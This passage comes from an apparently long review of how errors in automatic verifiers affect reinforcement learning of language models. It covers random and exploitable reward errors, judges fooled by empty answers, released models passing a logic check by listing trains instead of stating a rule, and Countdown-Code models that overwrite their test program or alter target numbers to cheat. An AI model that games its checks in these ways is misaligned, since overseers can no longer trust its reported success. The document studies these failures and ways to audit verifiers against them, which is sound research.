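The judge does worst on hard puzzles, where wrong answers are so common that most of the answers it accepts are wrong. Answer matching has almost the same *J*, but it never rewards an invalid grid, and its signal on hard puzzles is more than twice as strong as the judge's.

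### Random errors

Suppose each error is a matter of chance, like a coin toss that ignores what the answer contains. Rad and colleagues model how the share of wrong answers, *w*, then changes during training:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except *J* is positive, so the share of wrong answers falls toward zero if *J* is positive, rises toward one if *J* is negative, and shows no trend if *J* is zero. In this theory, random errors change how long training takes but not its final result. Late in training, when few answers are wrong, false negatives cause more delay than false positives. Doubling the training time cuts the number of remaining wrong answers to a quarter if there are no false negatives, but only to a half if there are.

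Rad and colleagues tested the theory by randomly altering the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python programs. The model improved when *J* was positive and got worse when it was negative, but even with a positive *J* it did not catch up with error-free training in the time available. At *J* = 0.3 it scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. According to the formula for the gap, false positives did more harm here because this policy was usually wrong.

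Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes *J* only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although *J* was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

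In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Gupta and Joshi found that the pattern of errors also matters. When all the rewards in up to 15% of groups were reversed, the best result stayed within 2 points of error-free training. Reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. An error across a whole group gives the policy wrong feedback on one question, while scattered errors distort the comparison in many groups.

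More computation does not always make up the loss. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on school mathematics with random errors in the reward, and the accuracy gap persisted when the number of answers per question was increased. The theory is about training for longer rather than sampling more answers at each step, so this does not test it directly. Gupta and Joshi point out that, with the common penalty for drifting from the original model, the theory predicts a final accuracy that depends on *J*. Even unlimited training might therefore not close the gap.

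A trainer who knows both error rates can correct for them by replacing the verifier's reward *r* with (*r* − *p*)/*J*, which equals the true reward on average. For the judge above, an accepted answer would count as 1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67. These values are farther apart than 0 and 1, so the correction makes individual updates noisier, especially when *J* is small. The correction also has to come after the group comparison, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel it. With real verifiers, Cai and colleagues gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward.

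False positives cause particular trouble on puzzles the policy cannot yet solve. Budianu and Bejar make this point in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown* about an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare successes. Group-relative advantages also give rare successes extra weight. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get. A complete rule check would accept none of the eight, but a judge with a 33.6% false-positive rate would accept at least one answer in 96% of such groups. These misleading updates tend to cancel out over many puzzles if the judge's errors are random, but they add up if it keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer.

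### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such systematic errors. Their task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so they could add a chosen error to the reward and still measure how many answers were really right. They trained two models for 500 steps, with four answers to each problem, and then tested them on new problems:

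| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact check | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
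| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed training, though OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting a common format did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid that format. The last three verifiers, which consistently accepted certain wrong answers, did much more damage. Even the scores in the sixties reflect less improvement than they seem to, since the untrained Qwen model solved 53.3% of the problems when it sampled its answers less randomly.

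When near misses counted as right, the models soon earned the reward on almost every attempt. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the attempts within most groups earned equal rewards and training stalled. When the verifier rewarded the word "Certainly", the models added it to otherwise normal solutions and again had little more reward to gain. When it rewarded "python", they began to write Python-like code and make up the output, since they couldn't run the code. Training reinforced this habit, which produced wrong answers.

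To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. It is the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, calculated with the exact check:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

Here *S*ₜ is the set of responses containing trigger *t*. For example, a group of eight responses might have two right answers, each with a true advantage of +1.73, and six wrong ones, each with a true advantage of −0.58. The trigger's conditional advantage is +0.58 if it appears in one right answer and one wrong one, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong answers.

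They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Original responses containing it | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

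The first two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but only the common one ruined training. The model ended up repeating its instructions, which contained the phrase, instead of solving the problem. The rarer phrase disappeared as the model learned to solve problems without it. Phrases that tended to occur in correct answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare.

*J* does not predict these outcomes. The "python" verifier started with very few false positives and ruined training, while a verifier that rejected every answer in English started with a *J* close to zero and only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified. In another test, accepting near misses only above or only below the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to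 worse results, probably because one-sided errors taught the model to aim too high or too low.

The outcome also depends on the policy. An instruction-trained Qwen model never wrote "python", so that error had no effect on it, but accepting near misses made its performance collapse at every tolerance tested except the tightest. The base models did not exploit the "python" error when it occurred only half the time, probably because a wrong answer then earned 0.5 on average, less than a model could earn by learning to solve the problems.

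With an exact check once every 10 steps, training was delayed but no longer plateaued. Preventing collapse took an exact check every second step, and in most cases the trigger remained, alongside correct reasoning. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a trainer observes during ordinary training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a verifier accepts, so outside information of this kind is needed. The paper's method adds audits that independently judge whether answers are correct. In its experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and raised the share of right answers.

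### Real verifiers for mathematics

Egashira and colleagues chose their errors by hand. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) examined verifiers that researchers use for mathematics. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training sets and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each one right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000 responses.

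Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (1 − *q*). On responses from a strong model, three rule-based verifiers had a precision of at least 99%, but their recall ranged from 78% to 95%. In one problem, the stored answer was the angle π/4, and the verifier rejected "45°". Recall was lower on responses from stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. On general science questions, recall was only 35% to 58%.

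Language models recognised many of these rejected answers. Huang and colleagues therefore built hybrid verifiers, in which a model re-examines only the answers that the rules reject. They used different verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B and report the best result from each run:

| Training problems and test | Before training | Rules only | Rules plus general-verifier | Rules plus their own fine-tuned judge |
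|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six mathematics benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, same benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, science questions | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

General-verifier is a published judge with 1.5 billion parameters. On DeepScaleR, an ordinary model of the same size did slightly better still, at 57.3, and increased training time by about a quarter. Accepting more correct answers can therefore improve the final result as well as speed up training.

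In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, rejecting a common format did little lasting harm because the model could write the same number in another form. A long algebraic expression may have no form that the policy would write and the rules would accept, in which case the policy gets no reward for that problem however often it solves it. *TinyV* also found that repairing false negatives improved the final score. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 points and report that 38.5% of the 226,000 rejected responses in *TinyV*'s audit were correct.

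The fine-tuned judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues had trained to recognise right answers. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But when the judge supplied the reward for training on DeepScaleR, that reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while the share of answers that GPT-4o rated as right fell steeply. The policy had learned to produce text that contained no real answer but that the judge accepted. The table gives the best result from each run, so it does not show the full extent of this decline.

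Huang and colleagues then tested many judges on 13 kinds of empty, meaningless or misleading answer. Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict were often fooled, in one case 77.9% of the time. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but size alone did not reliably prevent errors. Two judges trained to give a verdict directly were almost never fooled by the main kinds of answer. One explanation is that the text of an answer can influence a judge's written reasoning, and has less opportunity to influence a direct verdict.

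They also trained a policy with one of the direct judges. The judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and accuracy did not collapse. This is encouraging, but it was a single run with a 7-billion-parameter policy. The original judge, before fine-tuning, had weaknesses that the policy never exploited, perhaps because the policy was not capable enough to find them. A successful run is therefore limited evidence that a judge has no weaknesses a stronger policy could exploit.

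### The pattern across studies

Gupta and Joshi's survey finds much the same pattern in mathematics, programming and other tasks. Random errors mostly slow learning, false positives that the policy can trigger may cause training to plateau or collapse, and other systematic errors tend to reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect. Zhang (2026) gives an example of systematic errors that had little effect. Incomplete tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems differed by only 0.2 points from that of a policy trained with stricter tests. The incomplete tests rewarded some incorrect programs, but the policy did not learn to produce more of them.

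Rule-based checks can also accept wrong answers, and learned judges can also reject right ones. Tests for programs often accept faulty code because they cover too few cases. In one test, the learned reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, which gives a *J* of 0.588. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially altered, and a policy in training might produce more convincing ones.

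Error rates can also change as the policy improves. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. Its false-negative rate was 0.6% on the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% on the hardest quarter. The study tested different models rather than following one policy through training, but its results suggest a *J* measured before training may soon be out of date.

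Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. This matters because Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones, while models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the model may have seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from their opening words. Newly generated tasks, such as the sums that Egashira and colleagues used, reduce this risk.

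### How far the findings carry over to puzzles

For Sudoku, a complete rule check can err only by failing to read a correct answer. A grid has a simple standard form, unlike a long algebraic expression, so the policy can usually learn a layout that the program can read. Formatting errors should therefore delay training more than they do lasting harm, as in the arithmetic experiment. The exception is a policy that never produces a readable answer early in training and so never receives a reward.

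Wrong stored answers are a more serious risk for puzzles that rely on answer matching. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Zhu and Kang (2026) in which a model's own mistakes replaced stored answers to mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Rechecking the answers helped, but correcting the reward for the known error rate did not, because the errors were not random. These findings fit the results of He and colleagues, whose policy did worse with answers that a language model had worked out in words than with answers computed by code.

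Partial credit, which hindered Sudoku training in the experiment by Li and colleagues, resembles a verifier that accepts near misses. But a complete solution still earns more under partial credit, so there is still an incentive to finish the puzzle, even if training uses it poorly.

An exact check is also of little use if the policy can change it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested this with Countdown number puzzles, where the model could overwrite the program that tested its answer. Six models were first trained to imitate example solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated. According to Gupta and Joshi, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reward training, and their share of correct solutions collapsed. Of eight models trained without the examples, two learned to cheat and stopped improving at the puzzles themselves. The cheating carried over to ordinary programming tasks, though less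 often to harder ones.

A policy cannot alter a verifier that only reads a grid from its response, but the designer must still make sure that the verifier's rules cover the whole task. In a study by Helff and colleagues (2026), an exact program checked only part of what a logic task required, and the reward and the model's true performance diverged from about step 250.

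## Rule checks that test only part of the task: training experiments and tests of released models

A bug-free rule check can still reward wrong answers if it tests conditions that all right answers meet but some wrong answers also meet. Any readable answer that such a partial check rejects is wrong, but an answer it accepts may be wrong too.

### How a correct program can reward a wrong answer

In the puzzle Slitherlink, the player draws a single closed loop along the lines of a grid, and each number gives how many sides of its cell belong to the loop. A program can test each number by counting the lines drawn on the cell's four sides, and each corner by confirming that either no lines or two lines meet there. Two separate loops can pass all of these tests. To reject them, the program has to follow one loop all the way round and confirm that no other lines remain.

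The logic-puzzle benchmark *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) separates direct rules, for which a program can mark the offending cells, from global rules like this one. *ComBench* (2026), which tests language models on olympiad combinatorics, requires its checking programs to reject objects that satisfy only the local constraints.

A check can also compare answers too loosely. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four programs that compare mathematical answers with stored ones. One of them accepted any number within 0.01% of the stored answer. When the stored answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000. It rejected every such answer when the stored answer was below 10,000.

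In other cases the program tests a stand-in for the goal. For example, a predicted sushi ranking can be valid without matching anyone's taste. Zhang and colleagues did not use validity alone as a training reward, but two studies from 2026 trained models on a stand-in.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models facts about trains and their cars, together with each train's direction. The model had to write a logical rule that explained which trains go east. Their small example has two trains:

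| Train | Colour of its car | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | red | east |
| train1 | blue | west |

A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". In the logic language Prolog, this is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

The check adds the model's answer *H* to the known facts *B* and looks at what follows. It accepts *H* if

$$B\cup H\vdash e\ \text{ for every eastbound label } e,\qquad B\cup H\nvdash e'\ \text{ for every westbound train's claim } e' \text{ to go east}.$$

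But the model can also answer with just `eastbound(train0).`, from which Prolog derives that train0 goes east. Prolog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so train1 does not go east. Both labels are correct, so the check accepts the answer, even though the answer contains no rule for classifying a third train.

To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car, keep colours and other properties the same, and check again. In the example, train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The rule about red cars still labels t1 as east and t2 as west. The list fails because it still refers to train0, which no longer exists, so it derives nothing about t1.

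The test works because a rule that mentions no object by name cannot be affected by the names. If Φ is the renaming, then for any such rule

$$B\cup H\vdash \text{eastbound}(x)\iff \Phi(B)\cup H\vdash \text{eastbound}(\Phi(x)).$$

Helff and colleagues call an answer a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can apply it to models whose developers keep their reasoning private.

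Renaming does not catch every answer that just lists the eastbound trains. A model could describe each eastbound train by the exact colours and lengths of its cars and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after renaming because it contains no names. Testing it on trains the model has not seen would catch many such lists.

### Shortcuts in released models

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 Nano produced 368 of these 498 shortcuts, but the other models' shortcuts also occurred mostly in the harder levels.

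Some answers just listed trains. Others looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote one under which a train goes east if it has any car from a list of named cars running from car0_1 to car10_1.

GPT-5 Mini took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. The share of tasks it really solved also rose, from 55% to about 80%. On hard tasks where it fell back on a list at higher effort, the model may have given a wrong rule at low effort.

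The group's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* adds many other models, some newer than GPT-5. The last column below, calculated by adding the shortcuts to the genuine solutions, is the score that a label-only check would have given.

| Model | Tasks really solved | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Score under the label-only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 79.5% | 83 | 87.8% |
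| GPT-5 Nano, medium effort | 47.0% | 368 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 4 | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 80.8% | 0 | 80.8% |
| o3 Mini | 62.2% | 140 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 66.0% | 0 | 66.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.5% | 0 | 65.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 53.5% | 0 | 53.5% |

GPT-5 Nano would have ranked above GPT-5 under the label-only check, although GPT-5 Nano found a genuine rule in fewer than half of the tasks. The leaderboard lists 83 shortcuts for GPT-5 Mini at high effort, while the paper's text gives 84.

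Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. This comparison is limited because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and the models differ in many other ways. OLMo-3, whose developers publish their training recipe, was trained with RLVR, yet neither its 7-billion- nor its 32-billion-parameter version took any shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning, took 13. The comparison between OLMo-3 and OLMo-3.1 is closer, but it rests on one pair of models and few shortcuts.

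The leaderboard weakens the conclusion further. As of July 2026, 30 of its 56 combinations of model and effort setting had no shortcuts, and OpenAI's models accounted for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts. Among OpenAI's models, o3 Mini took 140 and the later o4 Mini only 6. So reasoning models do not generally list the trains, and Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly as many tasks as GPT-5 without doing so. More effort does not always lead to more shortcuts either. GPT-OSS 120B took 4 at low effort, 57 at medium and 11 at high.

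The counts do not show why the newer models avoid the shortcut. Their developers may have used better checks or different tasks, or the published test may have influenced later training data.

### A training experiment that changed only the verifier

Comparisons between released models cannot isolate the effect of the reward, so Helff and colleagues also ran a training experiment. They started two runs from the same 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, taken from before its RLVR stage. The runs differed only in their reward, which was the label-only check in one and the renamed check in the other. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took about two days on 64 GPUs.

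In the label-only run, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the label-only score kept rising while the score under renaming levelled off. By the end they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

This comparison is good evidence that the loophole in the check caused the shortcuts, since nothing else differed. It does not show that OpenAI's models learned to take shortcuts in the same way. It is also only one comparison, using one fairly small model on one kind of task.

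Group-relative advantages are a likely reason that shortcuts are concentrated at the harder levels. If a list is the only accepted answer in a group, training reinforces it as strongly as it would a lone correct rule. This happens more often as tasks get harder, because the policy finds the correct rule less often.

Flawed checks do not always do this much damage. The incomplete Python tests mentioned earlier, from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), barely affected accuracy on new problems. Those tests accepted many unrelated mistakes. In the largest group of accepted errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and a policy cannot easily turn 55 separate mistakes into a habit. A gap in a check is therefore most dangerous when one easy trick passes on every task, as listing the trains does.

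### Learning only from rejections

In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train with a partial check without rewarding the wrong answers it accepts. One of their tests used ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from clues which features belong to which house. They checked only the answer's format and whether its entries were allowed values, without testing it against the clues. A puzzle with four houses and four features has 24⁴ = 331,776 possible assignments in which every house has its own value of each feature. All of them pass this check, but only one is the solution.

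Before training, 73.0% of the answers that the check accepted from Qwen3-4B were wrong, as were 77.5% of those it accepted from the larger Qwen3-8B. The check caught 34.8% of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers and 56.2% of Qwen3-8B's. Qwen3-8B still had the higher share of wrong accepted answers because it solved fewer puzzles. The figures imply that about 11% of its answers were right, compared with about 19% of Qwen3-4B's.

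Take a group of eight answers of which the check accepts six. Ordinary training gives each accepted answer an advantage of +0.58, right or wrong, and each rejected one −1.73. Xu and colleagues give the accepted answers no reward and only make the rejected ones less likely. Their loss for a group is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{y\ \text{rejected}}\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\beta}\right),$$

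where *G* is the group size, *c* the number of accepted answers, π_ref the original model and β a constant, set to 0.1. Two features keep the training stable:

- The push against a rejected answer fades as that answer becomes rarer than it was in the original model. Without this, training could keep pushing against answers that the policy has almost stopped giving.
- The factor *c*/*G* is 0.75 in the example and zero when the check rejects the whole group. In that case nothing in the group suggests which other answers should become more likely.

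The method has a built-in limit on ZebraLogic. Making rejected answers rarer makes all other answers more common, including wrong arrangements that pass the check. If training removed every rejected answer and left the proportions among the rest unchanged, the share of right answers would rise to 27.0% for the smaller model and 22.5% for the larger one. Any further gain would have to come from better reasoning, which the check does not directly measure.

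Xu and colleagues measured the share of puzzles that a model solved at least once in 16 attempts:

| Training on the partial check | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 56.25% |
| Ordinary (GRPO) | 74.38% | 60.62% |
| Rejections count ten times as much as acceptances | 75.00% | 59.38% |
| Rejections only | 79.37% | 66.25% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 160 puzzles, so the smaller model solved eight more puzzles when it learned only from rejections than it did with ordinary training, and the larger model solved nine more. The models were tested on the same puzzles they trained on, so although the reward never revealed the solutions, the result does not show how the models would do on new puzzles.

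Counting success within 16 attempts also favours methods that keep the policy's answers varied. Xu and colleagues report single-attempt results only for programming, where ordinary training did better. On the CodeContests problems, the smaller model solved 37.2% in one attempt after ordinary training and 26.9% after learning only from rejections. With 512 attempts, it solved 48.5% after ordinary training and 67.0% after learning only from rejections. But someone who samples many answers needs a way to recognise the right one, which a partial check cannot provide.

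The evidence for the method is stronger on unfamiliar problems. After training on CodeContests with the method, the smaller model solved an average of 29.5% of the problems in three other programming collections within 16 attempts. After ordinary training it solved 23.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 23.7%. The method needs a check that catches many errors. On olympiad mathematics, where the model judged its own answers and caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, the method had almost no advantage over ordinary training.

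Ordinary training on the ZebraLogic check did not collapse, which is a little surprising because a policy could earn full reward without using the clues. The runs lasted at most 150 steps, but the gap in the train experiment appeared at about step 250. With longer training, the policy might have learned to ignore the clues.

### Would a complete check have prevented these failures?

One objection to both studies is that the researchers should have written a better check, and for ZebraLogic this is correct. Each clue relates a few entries of the table, and a short program can test it once someone has translated it from English. The puzzles also come with solutions, which Xu and colleagues used to score the final models. They left the clues out of the check on purpose, to imitate tasks for which nobody has a full check. Their results are therefore not evidence against using rule checks for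 logic puzzles, but they do show that a check is of little use without the clues.

The reply is only partly right for the train tasks. A better check did remove the gap, but someone first had to notice what was missing. *SLR* (2025), in which Helff and others introduced these tasks, defines a solution as an answer that yields all the eastbound labels and none of the westbound ones. A list of trains meets that definition, which the program tested completely. The fault was in the definition, because it didn't require a general pattern.

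*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), a paper on training agents to follow written policies, points out that a program can test its stated conditions exactly even when those conditions fail to capture what the designer wanted. In Sudoku, the rules and clues do capture what the designer wants. When the task is to infer a rule from examples, many rules fit the examples, and the designer has to decide which of them count as good answers before a program can test for them.

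### Testing a verifier before training

A symbolic solver can produce precise test cases for a constraint puzzle's verifier. The tester removes one family of rules, runs the solver on the rest, and checks whether the verifier rejects the solution. If the solver ignores the box rule of Sudoku, it returns a grid with correct rows and columns but probably some repeated digits in the boxes. A verifier that accepts a grid with these repeats is not testing the boxes properly. A random grid would be a poor test because it breaks so many rules that almost any check would reject it.

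*SafeDSE* (2026), a tool for planning how safety-critical software runs on its hardware, used this method with 18 families of constraints. The solver produced 108 solutions that broke an omitted rule, and the verifier rejected them all. It also rejected 421 deliberately corrupted solutions and accepted all 4,113 valid ones from the experiments. An earlier version of the verifier had accepted half of the corrupted solutions in which a required field was missing. Omitting a rule led to solutions that broke it in only 14 of the 18 families, because a solution can obey a rule by chance. Requiring the solver to break the omitted rule would avoid this.

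For small puzzles, a rule checker can be tested on every possible answer. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical constructions, tested some of its checkers against the definitions in this way on small instances. A 4×4 Sudoku grid can be filled in 4¹⁶ ways, about 4.3 billion, and a fast program can try them all. A correct checker of the rows, columns and boxes must accept exactly 288 of them.

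To find false negatives, Xin rewrote stored answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. The four programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one program's failures, so many of them would be easy to fix. The same method suits puzzles. Adding spaces to a Sudoku grid should not change the verdict, but changing one digit in a solved grid should make the checker reject it.

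Designers seem more likely to omit checks for unwanted changes than checks for required work. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) planted errors in correct runs of office and phone tasks. The verifiers rejected 252 of 261 runs with missing or wrong work, and the other nine had harmless omissions. But they accepted 42 runs that did the task and also changed something else, for example by sending a second payment request. Adding one line per task fixed the problem for the two faulty phone tasks. The paper also cites an audit of MathConstruct, a set of mathematical construction problems, in which the verifiers accepted all 127 invalid constructions.

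Checking a Sudoku answer against the original clues guards against the same kind of error. *Countdown-Code* shows what can happen without such a check. A 3-billion-parameter model learned from reward alone to cheat by changing the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could compute, and it did this in about 60% of its answers at the end of training. Comparing the numbers with the original puzzle reveals the change.

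Another approach is to run a quick verifier and a stricter one on the same answers and examine where they disagree. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, used this approach on deliberately flawed verifiers and repaired them step by step. A verifier that took the first number in a response as the answer accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison reduced it to 0. A separate test for contradictory answers made no difference. The procedure identifies which repairs matter, but because the faults were planted, the error rates do not show how common such faults are.

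Each repair can also make a verifier reject correct answers. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* recommends running the untrained model's answers through the verifier and looking for correct ones that it rejects. This revealed several such errors in the paper's own rules.

*VerifierBench* (2026) also tests its test cases. It breaks its verifiers, for instance by removing a required check, and keeps a task only if the task's test cases reveal every such change. It made 1,410 of these changes across 222 tasks.

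Zhang predicted where training would reward wrong programs by sampling 16 answers to each problem from the untrained model and checking them against both the ordinary tests and a much larger set. The problems whose tests looked weak were mostly the ones on which training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those rewards.

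Samples from an untrained model, though, show only the mistakes it already makes and can't reveal the tricks it will learn. In the train experiment, the two checks agreed closely for the first 250 steps, so an audit at the start might have found nothing wrong. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend recording a more trusted reward alongside the training reward throughout the run.

### Where a complete check is out of reach

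Some answers, such as "this puzzle has no solution", do not always have a short certificate. A solver can still write out a proof, which may be long, and a separate program can check each step. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes checkers of this kind that AI agents wrote and then proved correct. Two independent checkers for proofs of unsatisfiability agreed on 14,555 test cases, including about 3,200 that they had to reject.

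Even these checkers could check a proof correctly and still print the wrong verdict, because their formal verification did not cover the code that prints it. When the researchers planted six faults in that code, the altered programs still passed verification. After they extended the verification to cover the code, it caught all 23 faults planted there.

Proof checkers for mathematics have a related weakness. They can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 possible faults. Some statements were trivially true and others were impossible to prove.

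*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* deals with part of this problem by auditing each submission before scoring it. The audit compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, so the policy cannot make the problem easier by adding assumptions. It also rejects commands that make the proof tool accept a claim without proof, and a submission that uses one scores lower than no submission. In the runs with a 35-billion-parameter model, audit failures fell to 0.4% of submissions on one task and to nearly zero on two others. A person still has to make sure that the original specification describes the program they want.
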